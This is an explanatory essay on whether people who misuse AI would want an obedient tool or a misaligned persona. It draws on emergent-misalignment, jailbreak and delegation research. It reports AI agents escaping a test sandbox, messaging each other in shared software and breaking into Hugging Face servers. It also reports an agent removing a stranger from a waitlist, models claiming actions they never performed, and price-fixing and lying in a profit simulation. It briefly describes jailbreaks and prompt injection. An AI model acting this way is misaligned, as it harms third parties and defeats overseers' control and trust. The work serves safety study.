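# Do People Who Misuse AI Want an Obedient Tool or a Misaligned Character?

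## What separates a compliant tool from a misaligned character?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law, and a misuser is a person or group that does this. A misuser may want a compliant tool or a misaligned character. A compliant tool is a model that carries out its operator's requests, including harmful ones, and pursues no aims of its own. The operator is whoever runs the system and gives it orders. A misaligned character is a persona, enacted by the model, that pursues harmful aims nobody ordered. Whether such a character would be useful to a misuser is a separate question from whether it would be dangerous.

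An extortionist who has copied a company's customer files might ask a model for a ransom letter. A compliant tool writes the letter with the sum and deadline the extortionist named. A misaligned character might write an identical letter. It might also mislead the extortionist, for instance by including a detail that identifies the sender. Or it might draft threats to the customers instead of the company, though the customers have little money and good reason to call the police. People usually call it blowback when a system harms its operator by doing something the operator did not want.

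### Refusals, jailbreaks and personas

Most commercial assistants would refuse to write the letter, because their developers train them to turn down such requests. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to fulfil requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A helpful-only model is a version that was never trained to refuse; OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes experiments on one. The extortionist still decides what the letter is for when using a jailbroken or helpful-only model.

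*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains personas by how language models are trained. A model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text, and to do this well it has to imitate the real people and fictional characters who appear there. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it. On this account, the assistant is itself a persona, and a misaligned character is a different persona produced by the same model.

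A misaligned character can emerge without anyone specifying all of its behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to coding. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI produced the same effect by training a model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the retrained model began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, whereas the original had suggested freelance work.

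Marks and colleagues report a variation on the experiment that isolates the difference between a tool and a character. When the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, a model trained on them does not become broadly misaligned, even though the code is essentially the same in both versions. An obedient assistant writes flawed code when asked, while a malicious one does so secretly and without being asked, and the model later behaves like whichever kind of assistant the examples suggest.

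Researchers also test for the two conditions differently. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the blogger yongzx explains that jailbreak researchers give a model harmful requests and measure how often it complies, whereas emergent misalignment researchers ask it innocent questions and look for harm in the answers. The emergently misaligned models in that comparison were less safe overall than the jailbroken ones but refused harmful requests more often, so a misaligned model could still refuse to write an extortionist's letter.

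Asking a model which kind it is does not give a reliable answer. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained an open model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Of the resulting models that did harm, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

A villainous manner is also a poor guide to whether a model is a misaligned character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a malicious actor who uses a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, another knows the age but not the mileage, and the model lies to each about whatever that buyer does not know. The persona is a crook, but judged by its aims the model is a compliant tool, because every lie earns money for the operator.

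If an operator orders a villain with aims of its own and gets one, the model has in a sense obeyed. But the operator ordered only the character, so once it starts choosing its own victims, nobody has ordered the harm it does.

### Whose aims, and for how long?

The ransom letter is a single piece of text that the extortionist can read before sending. Many current systems do more than write. Shanahan and colleagues note that in computing generally, an agent is software that observes its surroundings and acts on them in a closed loop. With language models, the word usually means a model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one. Autonomy is how long a system acts without human direction. This is separate from whose aims the system serves, though the word "rogue" tends to conflate the two.

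The word "rogue" was widely used in the summer of 2026, when three large AI companies admitted within a fortnight that their models had broken into other people's computer systems. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, likewise finds no rogue AI in any of the incidents he describes. In one incident, OpenAI was running models through ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit software flaws. The company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards and was counting on a sealed-off test environment to stop the models from reaching the internet, but the models got out. The models' task was to break into systems, and they continued it outside that environment.

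Furze also gives smaller examples. Somebody's AI assistant bumped an Australian gym-goer off a waitlist, and a swarm of open-source agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific. Both cases can be explained without assuming that the AI had ambitions of its own.

A clear case of an agent acting alone for its own aims is harder to find. Stokel-Walker reported one candidate in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* in August 2026, a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. But an unauthorised action may still serve the assigned task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that stress tests do not establish that deployed models have malicious objectives, but do indicate how misalignment could become more dangerous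 as systems gain autonomy and tools.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Supervised: a person checks each step | Autonomous: many steps without a check |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's aims** | A model writes a ransom letter, and the extortionist reads it before sending it | A swarm of agents takes 2,500 personnel records from a government |
| **Own aims** | An altered model answers a plea for quick money with "rob a bank", and the user can ignore it | Agents take unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation (a doubtful case, since the actions may have served the assigned task) |

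Supervision is a matter of degree, and a system can go from supervised to autonomous in an afternoon if its operator stops checking its work. A supervised misaligned character is mostly a nuisance to an extortionist, who can throw out a bad letter, but an autonomous one may send the letter before the extortionist sees it. An autonomous tool can also misunderstand its instructions with nobody there to correct it, but it is still working for the extortionist.

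### Is the villain only acting?

The comparison between tool and character comes from a dispute about what models' misbehaviour is evidence of. *Community polls on alignment controversies*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to vote on the sceptics' claim that most current evidence of misalignment is really models role-playing a misaligned AI. The survey counts behaviour as role-play if it comes from a persona cued by the setup or from a misunderstanding of the task, rather than from goals that would persist across contexts.

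The sceptics have good evidence. Stories about machines that turn on people are common, and models learn from them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) identifies the training texts that most influenced answers in which an early AI assistant talked like a misaligned machine. For a model with 52 billion parameters, these texts were largely science fiction. For answers in which the assistant spoke as a superintelligence or a maker of paperclips, they were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, wrote about its secret goal of making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they think it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged any such goal.

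In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers cued the animals without noticing. In one widely cited study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, then treated its poor performance as a warning about how far anyone can trust such tests. The critics point out that a model simply following instructions would produce the same result. They liken a model to an actor playing a gangster. The performance reveals nothing fundamental about the actor's own desires and does not predict what the actor will do outside the play. They are criticizing the evidence for scheming, and do not say that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

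In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of answers several times with different settings for the automated judge, and the rate of emergent misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on nothing worse than unpopular aesthetic preferences, and about 6% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. They too don't dismiss the findings, but they ask for a more conservative reading of them as deceptive-looking behaviour that nobody has yet separated from role-play.

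Some people reject the question. One commenter on the forum survey called it meaningless because a language model has no serious mode to contrast with its acting. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar claim about models whose behaviour developers have not yet refined, describing them as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might have some agency apart from the character it plays.

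Whichever of these views is correct, one reply to the sceptics is that a role-played villain can still do damage. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that once an agent can use email or reach a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and a user tricked into sending real money will find "little consolation" in learning that it was all a performance. Malicious people could also summon the villain on purpose. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the better a model distinguishes good from bad, the more easily rogue actors may be able to turn it towards the bad. Its example of an evil persona is the one a New York Times reporter goaded out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on models trained to write insecure code, also showed that misalignment can stay hidden until a particular trigger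 appears, so a villain that appears on demand is at least possible. The model may play the villain poorly, though, since the models tested for *Too Good to be Bad* often replaced cunning with crude aggression.

Even if all of this is true, many misusers may not bother to summon a misaligned character. The extortionist wants to be paid. A compliant tool works directly towards that, while a misaligned character does so only when its aims match the extortionist's, which the extortionist can't count on. Anyone who could get either would therefore choose the compliant tool. If this is right, people will rarely summon misaligned characters, and the danger from malicious people will come mainly from models that do as they are told. Even the Communications of the ACM column offers some support for this view. It defines misaligning a model as realigning it to opposing values, and one of its cases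 is an autocratic state that bends a foreign chatbot's answers to its own ideology, so that the chatbot would be serving the state.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) takes a similar position, arguing that AI obedience may be more dangerous than AI rebellion. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew to serve its mission, whereas Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, attacks humanity to preserve itself. But the essay is mostly about systems that take a legitimate instruction too literally, so it is relevant to how much harm obedience can do, and hardly at all to what a malicious person would choose.

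The counter-reply rests on two assumptions: that the misuser has a purpose definite enough to put into an order, and that the misuser is the one who suffers when the system strays. The extortionist fits both. Somebody who wants uproar for its own sake may have no definite order to give, and some attackers do not run the system at all. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes the malicious user, who jailbreaks a model to get forbidden output, from the malicious third party, who tampers with an honest user's assistant through the material it reads. The third party uses indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a page, file or message so that someone else's agent will follow them. If that agent then goes out of control, its operator suffers the consequences.

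How well the assumptions hold therefore depends on the misuser:

- Criminals want money, through fraud, theft or extortion.
- State hackers break into foreign systems to spy or sabotage on a government's behalf.
- Propagandists want a chosen message to reach and persuade large numbers of people.
- People who want mass destruction mean to kill on a very large scale, and some of them do not expect to survive it.
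- Pranksters and publicity seekers want a reaction, preferably one that other people will see.
- Attackers who tamper with other people's agents want a system to act against the person who runs it.

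## How useful is each one to the person who runs it?

A misaligned character may refuse harmful requests more often than a jailbroken model and still do more harm when nobody asked for it, as in the comparison that yongzx discusses. Researchers test for unrequested harm with openers as mild as "hey I feel bored". They also test whether a model gets simple facts wrong, such as the capital of France, and whether it acts unethically to collect rewards. Wrong facts don't help the extortionist, because the extortionist is the person the model would be misleading. The size of the gap between the two kinds of model is uncertain because the sets of innocent questions are small. yongzx counts 56 in the original study and 44 in OpenAI's.

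A model can also comply with harmful requests without malice. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three different methods to make each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, comply with harmful requests. Anyone can download and alter these models. Every altered model scored close to 5 on a 1-to-5 scale of harmful compliance. Kabir and Tiganj then asked the models to rate how badly harmful requests broke safety policy and how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them. The models altered by one of the methods gave much the same ratings as the originals, so they still judged the requests harmful even though they fulfilled them.

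The surviving judgement could also stop a model. When the researchers told these models to reflect on safety before answering, Qwen's score fell from 5 to 1 and Llama's from 5 to 2.7. Kabir and Tiganj say that another route, which wrecked the models' ability to judge harm, left them barely responsive to reflection. That is true of Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. But Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as far as when its judgement had survived, so the results only partly support a link between recognising harm and stopping.

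The judgement the model retains does not hinder the extortionist, who will never ask for it. A model in this state is close to a purely compliant tool. It can classify the letter as extortion, and it writes the letter because someone asked. But compliance and character are not completely separate, since the models that kept their judgement also answered questionnaires about narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy somewhat differently from the original models.

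### How much ability does a compliant model lose?

A model that no longer refuses requests can still be bad at following instructions. After the most damaging of the three routes, both models agreed to nearly everything but did badly on a test of ordinary instructions. Llama also lost almost all of its arithmetic ability and scored zero on a coding test. The other two routes left these scores roughly unchanged.

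| Test (score in %) | Model | Unaltered | Most damaging route | Other two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Qwen | 68.9 | 24.9 | 66.8 and 69.5 |
| | Llama | 60.3 | 23.6 | 60.9 and 60.9 |
| Writing code | Qwen | 85.4 | 71.3 | 84.1 and 84.8 |
| | Llama | 68.3 | 0.0 | 68.9 and 66.5 |
| Grade-school maths | Qwen | 83.8 | 74.6 | 83.7 and 84.7 |
| | Llama | 76.9 | 2.4 | 77.5 and 77.0 |

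Some of the damage may come from the way the researchers ran the training. They acknowledge that they could not fully match the settings across routes and did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary. The gentler routes also reduced performance elsewhere. One of them lowered Llama's score on a test of common-sense reasoning from 71.7% to 65.4%.

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found a similar split in six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. One method of removing refusals lowered general helpfulness by 13.4% on average, and another by 2.2%. The first method also raised the share of long-conversation summaries with factual errors by 41 percentage points, while the second hardly changed it. After the first method, three of the six models gave less help with cyberattacks than before, one of them by a quarter.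 The cyberattack test is a weak measure of refusal, since the unaltered Llama model already helped with 98.1% of the requests, but it does show that a model can become more willing and less useful at the same time.

Altered models may also stop indicating when they can't do something. Kabir and Tiganj give an example in which a model's output stated that it had completed an action it had no means of performing. They did not measure how often this happens, but they did measure a related fault, generating made-up information about things that do not exist. Unaltered Qwen did this 61% of the time and unaltered Llama 16%. In the altered models that still recognised harm and had kept most of their abilities, the rates were 99% and 97%.

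If a model falsely tells an extortionist that it has sent the ransom letter, the extortionist will wait for a payment the victim doesn't know about. Further training can at least partly fix this problem. It lowered Llama's fabrication rate to 2%, but Qwen's only to 79%, and both models still complied with harmful requests almost as often as before. On another set of harmful requests, 67% to 82% of the compliant answers were valid, depending on the model.

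Depending on the method, someone who alters an open model can end up with a tool nearly as capable as the original, or with one that agrees to everything and does it badly. A misuser without the skill to test the result may not find out which they have until a job fails.

### What does a jailbreak cost?

Many commercial models run only on computers that their developers control. A misuser cannot edit such a model and has to get past its safeguards from outside, and doing so can spoil the answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much. Few people are qualified to grade instructions for a bomb, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology. For one test they reworded school sums so that they were about bombs and other alarming subjects, which was enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model,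 refuse most of them. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

A model that normally gets 80 answers in 100 right, but only 60 when jailbroken, has a jailbreak tax of 25%, because it loses a quarter of its correct answers. The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refuses, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer.

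Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and jailbreaks that worked more often were no more likely to preserve accuracy. Most attacks reduced the accuracy of the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, about as much as that of the versions with 8 and 70 billion. This suggests that safeguards gave some protection even when they failed, because the misuser often got a worse model. But the simplest attack in the study, which only told the model to ignore its instruction to refuse, did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from particular jailbreaks and not from compliance itself.

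Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested Claude models of increasing strength on five biology benchmarks, using 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to its maximum thinking effort. Even jailbroken, it scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did with no jailbreak. The most effective attack against Anthropic's safeguards reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

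Jailbreaks make models less accurate largely because many of them disguise the question, and a weak model often fails to work out what is being asked. Stronger models succeed more often, but the extra work still seems to interfere with difficult reasoning. Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score from 89.9% to 87.8% on a benchmark that mostly tests recall of biological facts, and from 97.0% to 73.2% on problems about planning a cloning experiment.

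The two papers reach different conclusions about whether the tax is lower for stronger models, which may be partly due to their methods. Nikolić and colleagues tested older models with attacks from the research literature. Zhu and colleagues got most of their attacks from experienced testers, and for each attack they kept the best result from ten ways of posing the question, much as a persistent misuser would. But they studied only one family of models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and most of their jailbreaks would not get past the safeguards that Anthropic had in place.

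Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. It averaged 58.6% with no jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered that score by 40% on average, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. When the same model answered single questions, the losses were 8% to 15%. The agents kept up their disguises only part of the time, and the researchers think a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability.

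The model in that test was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so its score dropped because of the disguise, not because of compliance. Disguise matters to a misuser who has to evade a developer's monitoring. An extortionist who runs an altered open model on a private machine has no monitor to deceive, so the model loses only whatever ability the alteration removed.

### What does a misaligned character deliver?

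A misaligned character may not give harmful answers reliably. Weckauff and colleagues put 350 questions about stereotypes, risky advice and sensitive social topics to each of their six altered models. They first scored one answer to each question, then drew ten answers to each and scored the most harmful. With ten draws, the share of harmful answers rose for every model and reached at least 87% for five of the six. Taking the worst of ten raises the figure for any model whose answers vary, so these numbers overstate how often an operator would get a harmful answer in ordinary use. But the increase shows that the same question can get a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next.

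The operator also can't rely on the model's description of itself to predict which it will be. Three of the models, trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice, had what Weckauff and colleagues call coherent personas. When given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, they chose the misaligned one as more like themselves in at least 96% of trials. In 99% of cases, the financial model also identified its own harmful answers as the sort of thing it would say.

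The other three, trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice, had inverted personas, meaning they did harm but always chose the description of the aligned AI. The insecure-code model claimed 97% of its harmless answers as its own but only 14% of its harmful ones. When the researchers asked all six models to predict how harmful their answers would be, the predictions were too high for the harmless answers and too low for the harmful ones, so an extortionist could not trust such a model to screen its own letters. The researchers repeated part of the work on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same two groups, though less sharply divided.

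Better-made misaligned characters are more consistent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes small research models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier models. Even so, an operator who wanted a misaligned character would see it in fewer than half of the answers.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested steadiness directly and in much larger models. They trained one copy of each of four models on insecure code and another on secure code as a control. The models included GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Every version then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

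Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and in 73% after it, compared with 48% for the control. The answers also became harder to repeat. Costa and Vicente measure this with a quantity they call robustness, based on how widely the ten answers spread when the same character meets the same question:

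robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of repeated answers

Robustness fell by 75% on average, so the spread grew roughly fourfold. But it also fell by 60% in the controls, so retraining of any kind caused much of the instability. The harmful training did produce larger swings. When a control model's answers varied, they differed by a single point about two-thirds of the time. In the models trained on insecure code, between half and three-quarters of the varying answers differed by two points or more.

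None of the four models showed a statistically detectable loss of knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, although the researchers used only 228 of its questions and could have missed a loss of two or three points. GPT-4o also made no errors on a simple test of following instructions. Some models declined more in open conversation. On a 100-point scale of coherence, GPT-4o fell from 99.5 to 95.8, and Qwen3.5 fell from 96.7 to 42.5. The control for Qwen3.5 also fell, to 76.7, and the control for the older Qwen3 was slightly less coherent than the misaligned version.

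Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, whether or not it also selects a villain. They found that unaltered models rated care and fairness lower when playing toxic characters, as one would expect of villains. But most of the models trained on insecure code, when answering without a role, rated care and fairness highly, along with nearly everything else. A misuser who trains a model this way to get a villain may get a less definite character instead.

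A model with steady knowledge but erratic conduct serves its operator poorly. An operator can plan around a model's ignorance. If a model always writes bad French, an extortionist can find someone else to write to French victims. Erratic conduct can't be predicted this way, so a model that has written nine good letters may still put the extortionist's name in the tenth. The model's intact knowledge makes the bad letter harder to spot, because it will be as fluent and well informed as the good ones. The extortionist then has to read every letter closely, which takes away much of the reason for using a machine.

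A misaligned character is more likely to stray from its orders during a longer job. If it has a 5% chance of straying at each step, independent of the other steps, it will finish a 20-step job without straying only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A compliant tool's mistakes accumulate in the same way. An operator can reduce those mistakes by switching to a stronger model, but a stronger misaligned character would still have its own aims.

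### Could an enacted villain carry out competent sabotage?

A misuser might put up with all this from a character that was exceptionally good at doing harm. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a model playing a villain could be that capable. Sceptics argue that such a model is still largely imitating the text it learned from, so its skill probably stays near the human level, and that no training has made it good at gaining power. They also doubt its skill because its vices appear together. They argue that a system working hard towards a bad goal would hide its bigotry and dangerous advice and pretend to be perfectly aligned, so a model that reveals its vices on unrelated questions is unlikely to outwit the people supervising it. That fits the finding in *Too Good to be Bad* that models cast as villains often fell back on crude aggression.

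Their opponents reply that a persona can have abilities that no human character had. Current assistants know exactly how to format commands for software tools, which nobody in the original training text knew, and they still behave much like characters. A misaligned persona could likewise use everything the model can do, and it might have a goal that it could reach more easily by escaping oversight. The opponents also cite an experiment in which a model with a misaligned persona sabotaged the kind of research meant to keep later systems safe. The sceptics accept that such a model may attempt sabotage but doubt that it would succeed. One sceptic would use a helpful-only model for practical work and expects personas to make little difference to the results.

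In Marks and colleagues' account, the persona supplies human-like intentions, and the underlying model's abilities determine how well it carries them out. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, and they cite OpenAI's finding that an internal feature linked to morally questionable characters drives emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. If they are right, villainous personas should become more capable as models do. But Anthropic, where they work, has said that longer and more intensive training after the first stage could make future models less like personas, so this pattern may not last.

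An AI does not always need a malicious character to do wrong competently. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. All of this served the operator's goal, but an operator who wanted to stay within competition law would have considered it blowback.

The misaligned character is unattractive to the extortionist whether or not the sceptics are right. If they are right, it will probably bungle the job. If they are wrong, it may be capable of a long and careful deception, and the extortionist is the person most exposed to it, having given the character access to the victim's files and the ransom account.

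Little of the evidence tests competent sabotage directly. Most of the altered models are small, with Costa and Vicente's work the main exception, and most of the tests are questionnaires, multiple-choice questions or single replies. A saboteur would have to follow a plan over many steps, hide it and adjust when something went wrong. Zhu and colleagues did test an agent on long tasks, but their model was compliant, so the test doesn't show how a misaligned character would have done on the same work.

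## When does it pay to hand a task to a machine with aims of its own?

An unreliable machine can still be worth using if the work is valuable, supervision is expensive and mistakes cost the operator little. A simple formula weighs these against each other:

U = pV − c − qL

U is the operator's expected payoff, p is the chance that the system succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the operator. c is the cost of supervision, q is the chance that the system follows its own aim, and L is the operator's loss if it does. The formula leaves out harm to the victims because it describes what a misuser would choose, not what would be good.

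### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A ransom is worth 100 to an extortionist. A compliant tool gets the ransom 60% of the time, and checking everything it writes costs the extortionist 10 in time and trouble. The tool has no aims of its own, so q is zero:

supervised tool: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

A misaligned character, or villain, works alone, which cuts the cost of supervision to 2. It succeeds only half the time because such characters behave erratically. There is also a 30% chance that it pursues its own aim, perhaps by exposing the extortionist, at a loss of 80:

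villain: 0.5 × 100 − 2 − 0.3 × 80 = 24

The extortionist could supervise the villain as closely as the tool. But even if this caught every deviation, the payoff would be only 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

Now consider a vandal who wants to deface a company's website, a job also worth 100, and who counts any stray damage as a gain. L is then negative. If L is −40, the villain is worth 0.5 × 100 − 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 60, while the supervised tool is still worth 50, so the vandal should choose the villain over the tool.

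That comparison favours the villain, however, because the villain works unsupervised and the tool does not. The vandal could also let an obedient agent work alone:

autonomous tool: 0.6 × 100 − 2 = 58

| System | p | c | q | Payoff to extortionist (L = 80) | Payoff to vandal (L = −40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tool | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Autonomous tool | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
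| Autonomous villain | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 24 | 60 |

For the vandal, the villain's lead falls from 10 to 2. Most of that lead came from not needing supervision, and an obedient agent can also work without supervision.

The villain and the autonomous tool take the same effort to supervise, so the villain is the better choice only if the user values stray damage enough to make up for the villain's lower chance of success. In the example, 0.3 × (−L) has to exceed 0.1 × 100, so the vandal must value stray damage at more than about 33, and enjoying it slightly is not enough.

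If the damage falls entirely on people the operator does not care about, L is zero and the villain is worth 48. That is twice what it was worth to the extortionist, but still less than the tool. An operator who is indifferent to stray harm can therefore tolerate a villain, but has no reason to want one unless it is also easier to get or better at the job. Someone who tampers with another person's agent, however, may want its operator harmed.

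### Poison gas and the wind

Armies have used weapons that could harm their own side. The British first used poison gas on 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France. Soldiers released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches and relied on the wind to carry it to the Germans, but in places the wind carried it back. The same thing happened to the Germans at nearby Hulluch in April 1916, when the wind turned during a gas attack. Incomplete figures put gas casualties there over three days at about 1,500 on the German side and 1,260 on the British side.

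Gas has no aims, so it is not a villain, but the wind corresponds to q. Neither army saw dependence on the wind as an advantage, and both came to rely more on artillery shells, which could deliver gas to the enemy's lines with less help from it. A commander can accept a high q more easily when someone else would bear the loss. The generals who ordered the releases were well behind the trenches, and the loss fell on their soldiers.

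### Why bosses usually prefer allies

Economists and political scientists study delegation in the principal-agent literature, where a boss (the principal) hands a task to a subordinate (the agent) who may have different interests and whose work the boss can't fully observe. One of the best-known results is the ally principle, that a boss should delegate more to subordinates who share the boss's aims. An ally is less likely to stray and needs less watching, so both q and c are lower.

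In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on assuming that bosses dislike risk. The payoff formula doesn't depend on that assumption either, since it values a certain gain of 24 the same as a gamble that averages 24. An extortionist who dreads prison would rate the villain even lower than the formula does.

The ally principle can fail when subordinates differ in ability or knowledge. A boss may do better with a skilled subordinate who disagrees a little than with an incompetent ally. For the villain to match the autonomous tool through greater ability or knowledge, it would have to get the extortionist's ransom 84% of the time when the tool gets it 60% of the time. A gap that large seems unlikely if the same underlying model can play both roles.

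Bargaining provides another exception. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a person can gain an advantage over an opponent by giving up some freedom of action. A seller who tends to give in, for example, might hire a negotiator who never does. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* applies this idea to a seller who deals with a buyer through an intermediary, and examines how the seller can motivate the intermediary while also gaining an advantage over the buyer.

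An extortionist might likewise want a negotiator that will not lower the price. A tool with a fixed price and no power to change it would be just as inflexible. The advantage comes from being unable to lower the price, and a machine doesn't need aims of its own for that.

### How violent groups handle the problem

Leaders of terrorist groups face the same choice with human subordinates. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) argues that they need a controlled amount of violence, because too much violence, or violence against the wrong target, can damage the cause as badly as too little. Their operatives often want more. People who are good at violence tend to like it, and underground cells hear little about the political effects of their actions and may come to value action for its own sake. In 2005, senior leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to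 be more careful about whom it killed, or "people will start fighting us in the streets".

Such trouble is common in terrorist groups. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, collected 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in such groups from the 1880s onwards. Of these, 57 describe significant problems caused by members who wanted different things. The real share may be higher, since most of the writers remembered their groups favourably and had reason to play down quarrels. Few Islamist militants write memoirs, but captured al-Qaeda papers show similar friction. In one, the group's military commander scolds an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest.

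Leaders can reduce these problems by giving more orders and keeping more records, but both make the group easier to catch. In 1986, French police seized a large cache of documents from ETA, the Basque separatist group, and used it to plan a series of damaging raids. A year later they captured one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the group's structure. Twenty-five of the 90 memoirs mention this kind of risky monitoring. Shapiro later wrote a book about the tension between secrecy and control, *The terrorist's dilemma*.

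Shapiro also models the problem mathematically. Possible targets lie along a line. The leader knows the best one, θ. The operative does not know θ and would in any case prefer a target at θ − d, where d measures how far their preferences differ. The leader can send a message about θ, but this makes the government more likely to identify the group and the attack less likely to succeed. Disagreement also makes the message harder to believe, because the operative knows that the leader has a reason to distort it.

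In these terms, a villain is a subordinate with a large d and a compliant tool is one with a d of zero. Someone who misuses a commercial model also risks exposure by communicating with it, because each instruction passes through the developer's computers and may leave a record there. This risk raises c. Even so, the extortionist's c would have to rise from 10 to 36 before the villain did as well as the supervised tool. A tool that worked autonomously would also avoid most of the burden of supervision.

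Terrorist leaders still employ people they can't fully control, partly because they have little choice. The recruits who can carry out an attack are often the ones who enjoy violence. Willing recruits are also scarce, and in Shapiro and Siegel's model a leader with only a few operatives may keep using a bad one because this helps motivate the good ones. Neither reason applies well to software. Anyone who has a compliant model can copy it, and the copies don't need motivating. A model can also have the skill without the taste for violence. For example, some of the altered models that Kabir and Tiganj tested still rated requests as harmful while carrying them out.

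The record of violent groups therefore supports the ally principle, at least for leaders with political goals. They treat a subordinate's own appetite for violence as a drawback they must manage to get the work done. Groups that want the world to end may not see that appetite as a drawback.

### Obedient agents overstep too

In Shapiro's model, even a loyal operative, one whose d is zero, can attack the wrong target if he does not know θ. An obedient AI agent can similarly do something its operator would have forbidden if asked. The invented example set q to zero for the autonomous tool, but the incidents of 2026 make that figure hard to defend if q also covers any damaging departure from what the operator wanted.

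Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian gym-goer who asked an AI agent only to move them up a waitlist. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation and, without being told to, used that flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

OpenAI's agents went much further while trying to pass the ExploitGym test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in shared internal software. They got onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

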